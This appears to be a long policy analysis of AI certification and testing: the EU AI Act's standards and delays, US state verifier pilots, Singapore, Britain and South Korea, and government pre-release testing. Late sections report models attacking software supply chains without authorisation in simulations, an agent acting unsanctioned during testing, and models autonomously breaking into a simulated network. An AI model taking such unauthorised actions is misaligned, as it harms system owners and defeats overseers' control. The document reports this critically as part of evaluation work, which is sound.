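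An ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate doesn't bring the same advantage. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a company loses nothing when it wrongly rejects a job applicant who never complains, but the Act is meant to protect that applicant.

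### Why the dates moved

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 legislators postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), standards, common specifications, other guidance, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were all late. The legislators argued that without them, compliance would cost companies much more than expected.

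The Commission had expected some of this. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It could have written common specifications itself but wasn't planning to, partly because it valued the consensus the committees produce.

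The delay is easier to defend to companies, which would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, than to job applicants, who must wait at least 16 more months for protection. Some will wait longer, because a maker can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the new date, without meeting the requirements, until its design changes significantly. This gives a hiring company a reason to launch a system in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible. Another weakness of the whole approach is its reliance on private committees, which missed their deadlines and led legislators to postpone the duties. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, either companies will have to meet the duties without them or legislators will have to decide whether to grant another delay.

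### The Commission as examiner of general-purpose models

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models, but these models need no notified body, declaration or CE mark. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

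The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If those don't settle the matter, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or for access to the source code. Depending on the findings, it can require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

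Before sale, a notified body checks every system submitted to it against requirements known in advance. The Commission chooses which models to examine, usually after release, and can investigate a danger that no standard covers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's method suits a few fast-changing models better than a fixed checklist would, but how well it works depends on the Commission's staff. The 2026 amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office but no figure. They also give the office more work, including supervising many systems that developers build on their own models. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise the small company's tool.

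### A trial on a real system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), researchers in Austria, tried out how a developer might assess its own system. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed a system from an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's facial expression and software changes the course of a film to match.

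The group had earlier applied the catalogue to the installation's original software. The software fell short in several areas, and nobody could fix the faults because its developers had abandoned it. For the new trial, the researchers rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and reassessed it. They had time for only two of the six subjects, reliability and fairness.

The rebuilt model picked the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, which seemed tolerable, but its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. The training images also came with no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness. The researchers added data and labels and enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to more than 300,000. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and they concluded that the system now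 satisfied the catalogue on both subjects.

This is good evidence that a structured assessment can push developers to find and repair faults, and that reading documents alone would have missed some of them. It also shows how much an assessor's judgement matters. The model was right 68% of the time but 79% confident, which looks overconfident, yet Autischer and colleagues counted the rise in confidence purely as an improvement. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%, which they accepted because older people were not the installation's main audience. They also judged a gap of almost eight points between racial groups acceptable. Each decision can be defended, but the people making them had built the system, and an outsider would at least have asked for their reasons.

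The researchers stress that their exercise does not amount to legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The Act also treats emotion recognition as a biometric use. If its duties applied today, a company selling this system would need a notified body to assess it, because the standards that would allow the company to do its own assessment don't yet exist.

### Whether self-assessment is too weak

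The obvious objection to internal control is that a company profits from passing its own hiring tool. Defenders answer that the company must produce a file that an authority can demand years later, and must sign the declaration in its own name. An authority that finds a breach can order the tool off the market and fine the company. For breaches of most of the maker's duties, the maximum fine is also €15 million or 3% of turnover. Authorities, journalists and trade unions can use the public register to find out which tools exist.

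The strength of this answer depends on how often authorities inspect. Suppose that careless testing would save the company €200,000, that a careless company would be fined €5 million if inspected, and that authorities inspect one hiring tool in a hundred. The expected fine is €50,000, so the company gains by being careless. Authorities would have to inspect more than one tool in 25 to change that. Nobody yet knows whether the EU will inspect that often, because the duties haven't begun and some of the national authorities were not yet in place when legislators voted for the delay. The presumption of conformity also makes an inspector's work harder, since it gives the company the benefit of the doubt on every point that a cited standard covers.

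Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool would not clearly be better at present. Few assessors have the right experience, and a queue would delay careful companies as well as careless ones. Internal control backed by random inspections seems a more sensible start. If inspectors often found poor documentation, the Commission would have the evidence it needs to use its power to require outside assessors. Without inspections, the critics would be right, because the CE mark on a hiring tool would be based only on the seller's own assessment.

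### Whether private bodies make public policy

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a different complaint to the Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can't see what they do there. The committee's minutes and working papers are confidential. Members are identified by the national standards body that appointed them, and under a code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's affiliations when they repeat what they heard. Yet the EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public has a right to see the finished texts.

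The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity driven by the market, but that it keeps control because it writes the request and can refuse to cite the result. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after citation, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. EU grants help groups representing consumers, trade unions, environmentalists and small businesses take part. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European consumer association ANEC has worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

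The Commission has little evidence about the committee's membership. It holds no official statistics and relied on a questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. "Independent" experts can include consultants whose clients are technology companies, so the complainants want consultants to name their clients. The Commission also argued that the Court's ruling doesn't apply to drafts and minutes because they are not law, and that publishing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

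The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied, and pointed out in a letter of April 2026 that the Court had not ruled either way on drafting documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). Legislators could require this in the new law on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

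Publishing minutes and affiliations would answer the complaint about secrecy, but it would not settle who should decide how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may show. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for texts that leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law. These demands conflict here, because a committee interprets the law if it sets a limit of, say, five points, and leaves the choice to each company if it sets none. Standards committees are well placed to say how to measure the gap, on how many applicants and with what margin of error. But the limit is a political decision, and elected legislators have a much better claim to make it, as does the Commission when it uses common specifications, which member states can vote down.

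## The case for voluntary certificates

Supporters of voluntary certificates would let a company sell hiring software without one, whereas the EU's rules will bind the company whether or not its customers care about bias. The government would make a certificate worth having by deciding which assessors deserve trust. Buyers would then prefer certified products, insurers would charge the makers less, and courts would treat a certificate as evidence that the maker took care. Something similar happened with electrical goods in the United States, where insurers helped start the testing company Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The insurers had to pay for fires, so they wanted the tests to be accurate.

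A legislature can set up a voluntary certification scheme without first agreeing on what every AI system must do, and if few companies apply, the state has lost little. The main weakness is that a careless company can choose not to apply.

### Regulatory markets

The theory behind several of these schemes comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor. They thought governments lacked the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves would be accountable to nobody. They proposed that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators able to achieve it. Those regulators would write the detailed rules, check the companies and charge them for the service. Each company would choose its regulator, and the government would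 penalise a regulator, or withdraw its licence, if the companies it oversaw failed to achieve the outcome.

Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as an example. Suppose a government allows at most one crash per million delivery flights. One private regulator might test every drone's camera against images designed to fool it, while another might monitor flights and ground any model that starts to behave oddly. The government would let companies choose either method, as long as the crash rate stayed within the limit. Neither regulator could offer a looser limit, so they would have to compete on price and the quality of their methods.

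In this proposal, a company must buy from a licensed regulator. American state legislators have kept the approved private assessors, which they call independent verification organisations, but dropped the obligation to use one. Hadfield still welcomed Connecticut's pilot as a working version of the idea, in a statement released by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these schemes. But the change matters because a company that finds every verifier too strict can do without one.

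### Connecticut's pilot

Virginia was the first state to act, but it only ordered a study. Its governor approved the bill on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The act, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until 1 November to report on whether a framework for independent verification organizations was feasible.

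Connecticut was the first to authorise a programme. Senate Bill 5, which the state enacted on 27 May according to the law firm Hunton, contained a pilot that would have started in July 2027. House Bill 5222 then repealed and replaced that version. The replacement is section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), under which the pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

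The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the two versions as substantially similar, but the supervision differs a little. The repealed version required a written agreement with each verifier and annual reports to the attorney general, according to the office's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Under the replacement, the Department of Consumer Protection approves the verifiers without such an agreement and receives the reports itself.

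The department may approve up to five verifiers. An applicant must list the harms it aims to prevent and, for each risk, propose a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it, a target, and a procedure for checking that verified models still meet the target. For example, a firm that wants to verify chatbots that answer questions about medicines could propose that at most one answer in a thousand may be dangerous, with pharmacists scoring a new sample every month. An applicant must also describe its staff's qualifications, its policies on conflicts of interest, and its procedure for suspending a verification.

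The Act names personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and "other harms", but leaves the applicant to propose how much risk is acceptable. This gives the state a smaller role than Fathom describes, which is to set the safety goals. Officials can reject the proposal, but they have no figure of their own to compare it with. A private body would make the first proposal on a political question, as in the EU's standards committees, but unlike those committees, a verifier would also have to win customers.

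The most distinctive reward is in court. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that two medicines are safe to take together, he falls seriously ill, and he sues the developer. If the state approved the verification for that risk, the developer can show it to the jury. It loses this right if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The Act allows this use only in private suits over injury or property damage, not against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer verified only for privacy therefore gains nothing in court.

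Even in the medicine case, the jury may give the verification as much or as little weight as it likes. American courts already often admit evidence that a company followed industry standards, so the Act may mainly add certainty. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $200,000. If verification cuts that chance by a quarter, it saves the developer $50,000 a year on average. If verification costs $150,000 a year, the developer would need another $100,000 a year from new customers or cheaper insurance to break even. Fathom says that verified companies will earn a "trusted seal of approval", which might attract some customers, but the Act does not provide for a seal.

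Legislators will learn fairly little before they have to decide whether to continue the pilot. The department must evaluate it by 31 December 2028, and an institute at the University of Connecticut must report the results a month later. HB 5222 delayed the start by three months but not the evaluation, which leaves 15 months to approve verifiers, verify models and observe whether harm falls. The evaluation is unlikely to show whether the pilot made anybody safer, though it can probably show whether companies took part.

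### California's retreat from a strong reward

California's SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward for certification. The original text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out, would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still have won, but only with enough evidence to overcome the presumption.

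Legislators removed the presumption and rewrote the scheme around a new state commission. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have published minimum standards for meeting state law and advanced standards for companies that went well beyond it. Amendments in August 2026 removed the commission and both sets of standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

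The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. The law doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or provide for a certificate for AI systems, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system or model. If a developer has been audited to a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

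The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the bill even after the August amendments. It complained that the bill did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, accreditation or evidence that their methods have been validated. This is a fair criticism of the final law too, although the agency can still include such requirements in its criteria.

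The alliance also predicted that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case somebody sued them. Supporters of voluntary certificates could reply that they want this pressure. The alliance's stronger objection is that the bill never explained how a standard comes to be "identified". The final law doesn't explain this either, so a developer can't be sure which audit a court will count.

Illinois chose compulsion instead. StateScoop reports that a law signed there in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of the major frontier developers.

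### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore's government began in 2022 with AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies could use to test their own systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness and to record how they managed those qualities. The toolkit had no pass mark, and its technical tests were better suited to conventional systems that classify or predict than to chatbots. The government made the code public in 2023 and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with companies.

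In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the foundation and Singapore's digital regulator tried out a market for AI testing by pairing 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Much of the work was deciding what to test. A general benchmark is little help in judging whether a hospital's summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, and the organisations seldom had suitable test data ready. Testers often learned more by examining the steps inside an application than by scoring its final answers. Many used language models to do the scoring, which made large tests affordable, but people had to check the scores.

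The pilot showed that outside firms could do useful work on real products, but it left buyers with no easy way to tell a good firm from a bad one. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is meant to address this. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. The programme will check a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as the government's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. It will also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and ask for a commitment to do business in Singapore. Applying is free, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

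This accreditation, like others, covers a firm's competence within a stated scope, not the safety of the systems it tests. According to the foundation, an accredited firm's assessment describes a system on the day of the test and doesn't cover later updates, new risks or problems caused by connecting the system to a customer's other software. A bank that buys a tested chatbot is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

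This is a modest promise, and the foundation can probably keep it. But its two roles could conflict, since it judges testing firms and also wants more of them in the market. It even offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. The number of applicants it turns down would be a useful sign of how serious it is.

### Britain, South Korea and the UAE

Britain already had companies selling AI assurance, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted. In its 2025 roadmap, the department counted 524 of these companies and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. It thought the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

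In the roadmap, the department weighed three ways to raise quality: certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with the people because the technical standards needed to judge methods and firms were still immature. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later form the basis of a professional certificate. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

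A qualified person can still apply a poor test, so this choice leaves the hardest problem, the quality of the tests, for later. It does suit a field whose methods keep changing, just as a good accountant remains useful after the accounting rules change. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026. But the Department for Education's proposed certificate for school products would still need accredited assessors, so officials may have to decide how to judge assessors sooner than planned in the roadmap.

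South Korea uses government purchasing to reward certification. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, public bodies buying "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care, hiring and loans, must give priority to certified products. Article 30 requires companies to make an effort to have such AI certified before supplying it, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. The science minister may also support voluntary testing and certification with guidelines, equipment, training and help for small companies. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, was already certifying AI products before the Act took effect.

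A company can estimate the value of a preference in public purchasing more easily than that of a possible advantage in a future lawsuit. If an AI system for hospitals could win $5 million in public contracts, and certification raises the chance of winning them by ten percentage points, the certificate is worth $500,000 in expected revenue. But the incentive is strong only for companies that sell to the state.

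The United Arab Emirates has a more centralised approach, built around a national laboratory that tests AI systems. A single laboratory can keep its standards consistent, but developers have no alternative if it is slow or its methods are poor.

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who tests or audits | Who pays | What the holder gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Verifiers propose them and the state approves | Up to five approved verifiers | The Act sets no rule | Evidence to use in some private lawsuits |
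| California | A state agency, for verifiers; verifiers propose their own methods | Designated verifiers | The developer may pay, at market rates | An audit that courts treat as relevant |
| Singapore | The AI Verify Foundation, for testing firms | Accredited firms | Clients pay for tests; accreditation is free | Recognition for the firm and introductions to clients |
| Britain (planned) | A consortium, for individual assessors | Private assessors | Their clients | A professional qualification |
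| South Korea | Certifiers, with state guidelines | Certifiers | The applicant, with state help for small companies | Priority in public purchasing |

### Whether competition lowers standards

Critics fear that verifiers will compete by being lenient. A developer that can choose its verifier has reason to prefer a firm that passes nearly everybody over one that fails half its clients. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A field experiment in India found that pollution auditors reported more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

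Clark and Hadfield answer that verifiers can't compete on leniency if the government sets the required outcome and measures it. This works for frequent harms. Suppose the limit is one dangerous answer in a thousand, and a lax verifier passes a chatbot that gives one in a hundred. An official who checks 2,000 answers should find about 20 dangerous ones, when the limit allows two.

Rare disasters are much harder to police in this way. Suppose the state accepts a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model causes a disaster, and a lax verifier passes 20 models that are each ten times as risky. There is about a 93% chance that none of them causes a disaster during the three and a half years of Connecticut's pilot, so the verifier's record would probably look perfect. Officials would have to judge its methods directly, and reliable methods are scarce. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in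 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

Connecticut's scheme has the most safeguards of those in the table. Officials see each verifier's targets before approving it and receive data from it afterwards. They can remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading, or whose materially deficient methods let through a model that then caused the harm they were meant to prevent. With only five verifiers, officials could compare them closely. But the department, which also handles liquor permits and home improvement disputes, has to do all this within its existing budget. The Act also doesn't specify whether models stay verified after their verifier loses its approval.

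California's main protection is a rule that lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a market rate but bars payment that depends on the result. A verifier could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again next year. Verifiers may also depend on developers in other ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for $400,000 worth of model usage in an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

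Singapore's testing firms have less reason to be lenient, because the scheme sets no pass mark for the systems they test. A firm could still please a client by choosing easy tests. The foundation could notice this at the annual renewal if it reads the test reports instead of relying on the firm's description of its methods. Britain's planned code of ethics would work only if somebody could strike off an assessor for breaking it. South Korea's public buyers could protect themselves by accepting certificates only from certifiers they trust.

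Stronger rewards would make the problem worse. California's original presumption of reasonable care would have attracted more developers than the final law is likely to, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them and weakened the legal case of anyone harmed by a badly checked model. A weak reward limits the harm from a bad certificate, but fewer developers apply, and verifiers that depend on those few clients can't easily afford to fail them. Legislators could partly avoid this dilemma by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and having officials retest a random sample of verified models. The data that Connecticut's verifiers must share would help the department decide what to examine, although it would need money and technical staff to run the tests.

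## The case for state testing without a certificate

The department that will supervise Connecticut's verifiers has no budget for testing AI models itself. Testing is the main job of Britain's AI Security Institute and a large part of the work of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body. Neither approves or certifies models. They examine a model, often before release, tell the developer what they found and let the developer decide what to do.

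The argument for testing without certifying is partly practical. A certificate needs a pass mark, which is hard to set for a skill such as hacking that defenders want in a model as much as attackers do. A government that only tests can report what a model did without ruling on whether that is acceptable, and can change its tests whenever models become too capable for them. A developer also has less reason to hide a model's worst behaviour from a tester who can't block its release.

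### How the two institutes get access

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and no British law requires developers to show it a model before release. The leading developers have done so voluntarily, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). They provide a pre-release version, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and may later send another. The institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer one that did better and became the first model to complete both of the simulated cyberattacks the institute was using at the time.

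CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST could receive major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and some frontier developers had not signed one. In May 2026 NIST announced that a task force from several agencies would test new models before the public could use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes this as a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

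In its first two years the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, examining their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, among other things. It measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The institute calls this an inexact predictor, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. It also studies what models do without permission. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

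Testing without a certificate mainly gives the developer a list of faults to fix, and nobody has to decide whether the system passed. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It put the lag at six to ten months in 2025 and later found that the lag had narrowed. With closed models, the British institute decides what to publish. It has been fairly open, and has published an incident report on an AI agent that did something unsanctioned during the institute's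 own testing.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with protecting computer systems from attackers who use AI. Section 3 sets up a procedure for testing the models that could help those attackers most.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, and a developer can ask about a model it is still building. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

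The order's threshold depends on capability, unlike the FRONTIER Act's, but it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold if it were bad at hacking. Because the benchmark is classified, outside researchers can't check whether it is any good.

If a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A company that runs a power grid, for instance, could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its systems before attackers get the same model. Suppose a developer plans to release its model to such companies on 1 February and to the public on 1 March. The government could then have it from 2 January, about two months before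 the public. Some news coverage, however, described the 30 days as running up to the public launch.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that, in return, the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that storing such details in federal systems makes those systems a more attractive target.

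An earlier draft of the order would have given the government more time, asking developers for access up to 90 days before release, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico. Trump had been expected to sign it in May but backed away over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between one leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days. A 90-day review would often have lasted longer than the gap between releases, whereas a 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the median gap.

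The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licensing requirement, but Congress can still pass one, and the administration keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. It had already used some of them. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer considering refusing a voluntary test has to take those powers into account.

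The large developers welcomed the order. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the White House, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", according to TechRadar. OpenAI wanted to go further and make reviews compulsory. The Decoder attributed this to business interests as well as real concern about safety, since such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

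The agencies completed the voluntary framework in August, but it soon became unclear how voluntary the process was. In late September a senior American official said that having the US government review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The MONITOR Act, introduced in December, would make the review a legal condition of release.

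### The dispute over British access

The framework puts the American government first in line and trusted partners second. It does not mention foreign governments. In September 2026 the White House put Britain's institute behind its own testers. Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, and not to the institute. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

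The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before it let partners have the models. That was a reasonable concern with a model that is good at finding security holes, because each extra organisation that holds a version without safeguards is another place from which it could leak. But Britain had no remedy when it was left without access. Bloomberg has described its institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but neither its funding nor its record entitled it to a model, and the companies broke no publicly known agreement.

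On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By then the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation, as Butcher wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that Britain regained access within three weeks of the first reports, much faster than any legislature could have acted. The two governments also have a common interest in knowing what these models can do. Even so, the institute's work depended on a decision by the American government that British ministers could only ask it to change. If the institute had stayed shut out, the public would also have learned much less about the most capable American models,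 because the American framework does not require anything to be published.

### A result: the Zero Energy test

The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range from 10 to 13 November, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. This one, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

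The designers of earlier ranges had left in a weakness for the model to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the aim was to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself. To succeed, a model had to find a weakness the designers had missed. However, nobody could be sure beforehand that the range was solvable, so if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret.

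The institute ran three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. In April the best model had only just managed The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve rule out luck as an explanation, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of about 80% would do as well roughly one time in fifteen. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed, but this is less certain evidence because the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

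Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits at length, and they matter as much as the score. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed in a real company. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

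The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. OpenAI reported that in its own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though about one attempt in twelve still worked.

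The British institute said its results agreed with the rating OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Outside confirmation is useful when a developer rates its own product, but the institute's test would have been more useful if OpenAI had called the model safe and the institute had found otherwise.

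OpenAI released the model anyway. It told the Guardian it had tightened the safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and added vetting for customers who wanted broader access. The institute had no power to decide whether that was enough. The institute published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's documentation appeared. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned organisations that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they faced. A hospital that never buys anything from OpenAI can act on that warning, whereas a certificate for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been of no use to it.

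### Candour without legal power

The November test took four days, a small fraction of the time the FDA needs for a new drug. The institute could work that fast because it had no application to process and nobody could appeal its findings. It could also introduce a new range within months of a model beating the old one. A certifier whose criteria named The Last Ones would have had to rewrite them, and the new criteria would also have been out of date by December.

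OpenAI's response to criticism is the best evidence that testers can stay candid in a voluntary system. The institute published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and six weeks later OpenAI still gave it the next model without safeguards. An institute that needs access to future models has a motive to soften its reports, but there is no sign that the institute did so in this case. Outsiders can't see what a tester chose to leave out, though, and under the American framework they may not see anything.

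Government testers can also combine their own classified knowledge with access to unreleased models that developers share under confidentiality rules. They would lose much of this ability if every result had to support a public certificate, because the certifier would need to explain what it had tested. Because of this secrecy, a hospital or bank choosing between two models has little information to compare them. A developer may still advertise that a government tested its model, and customers may take this to mean that the model passed.

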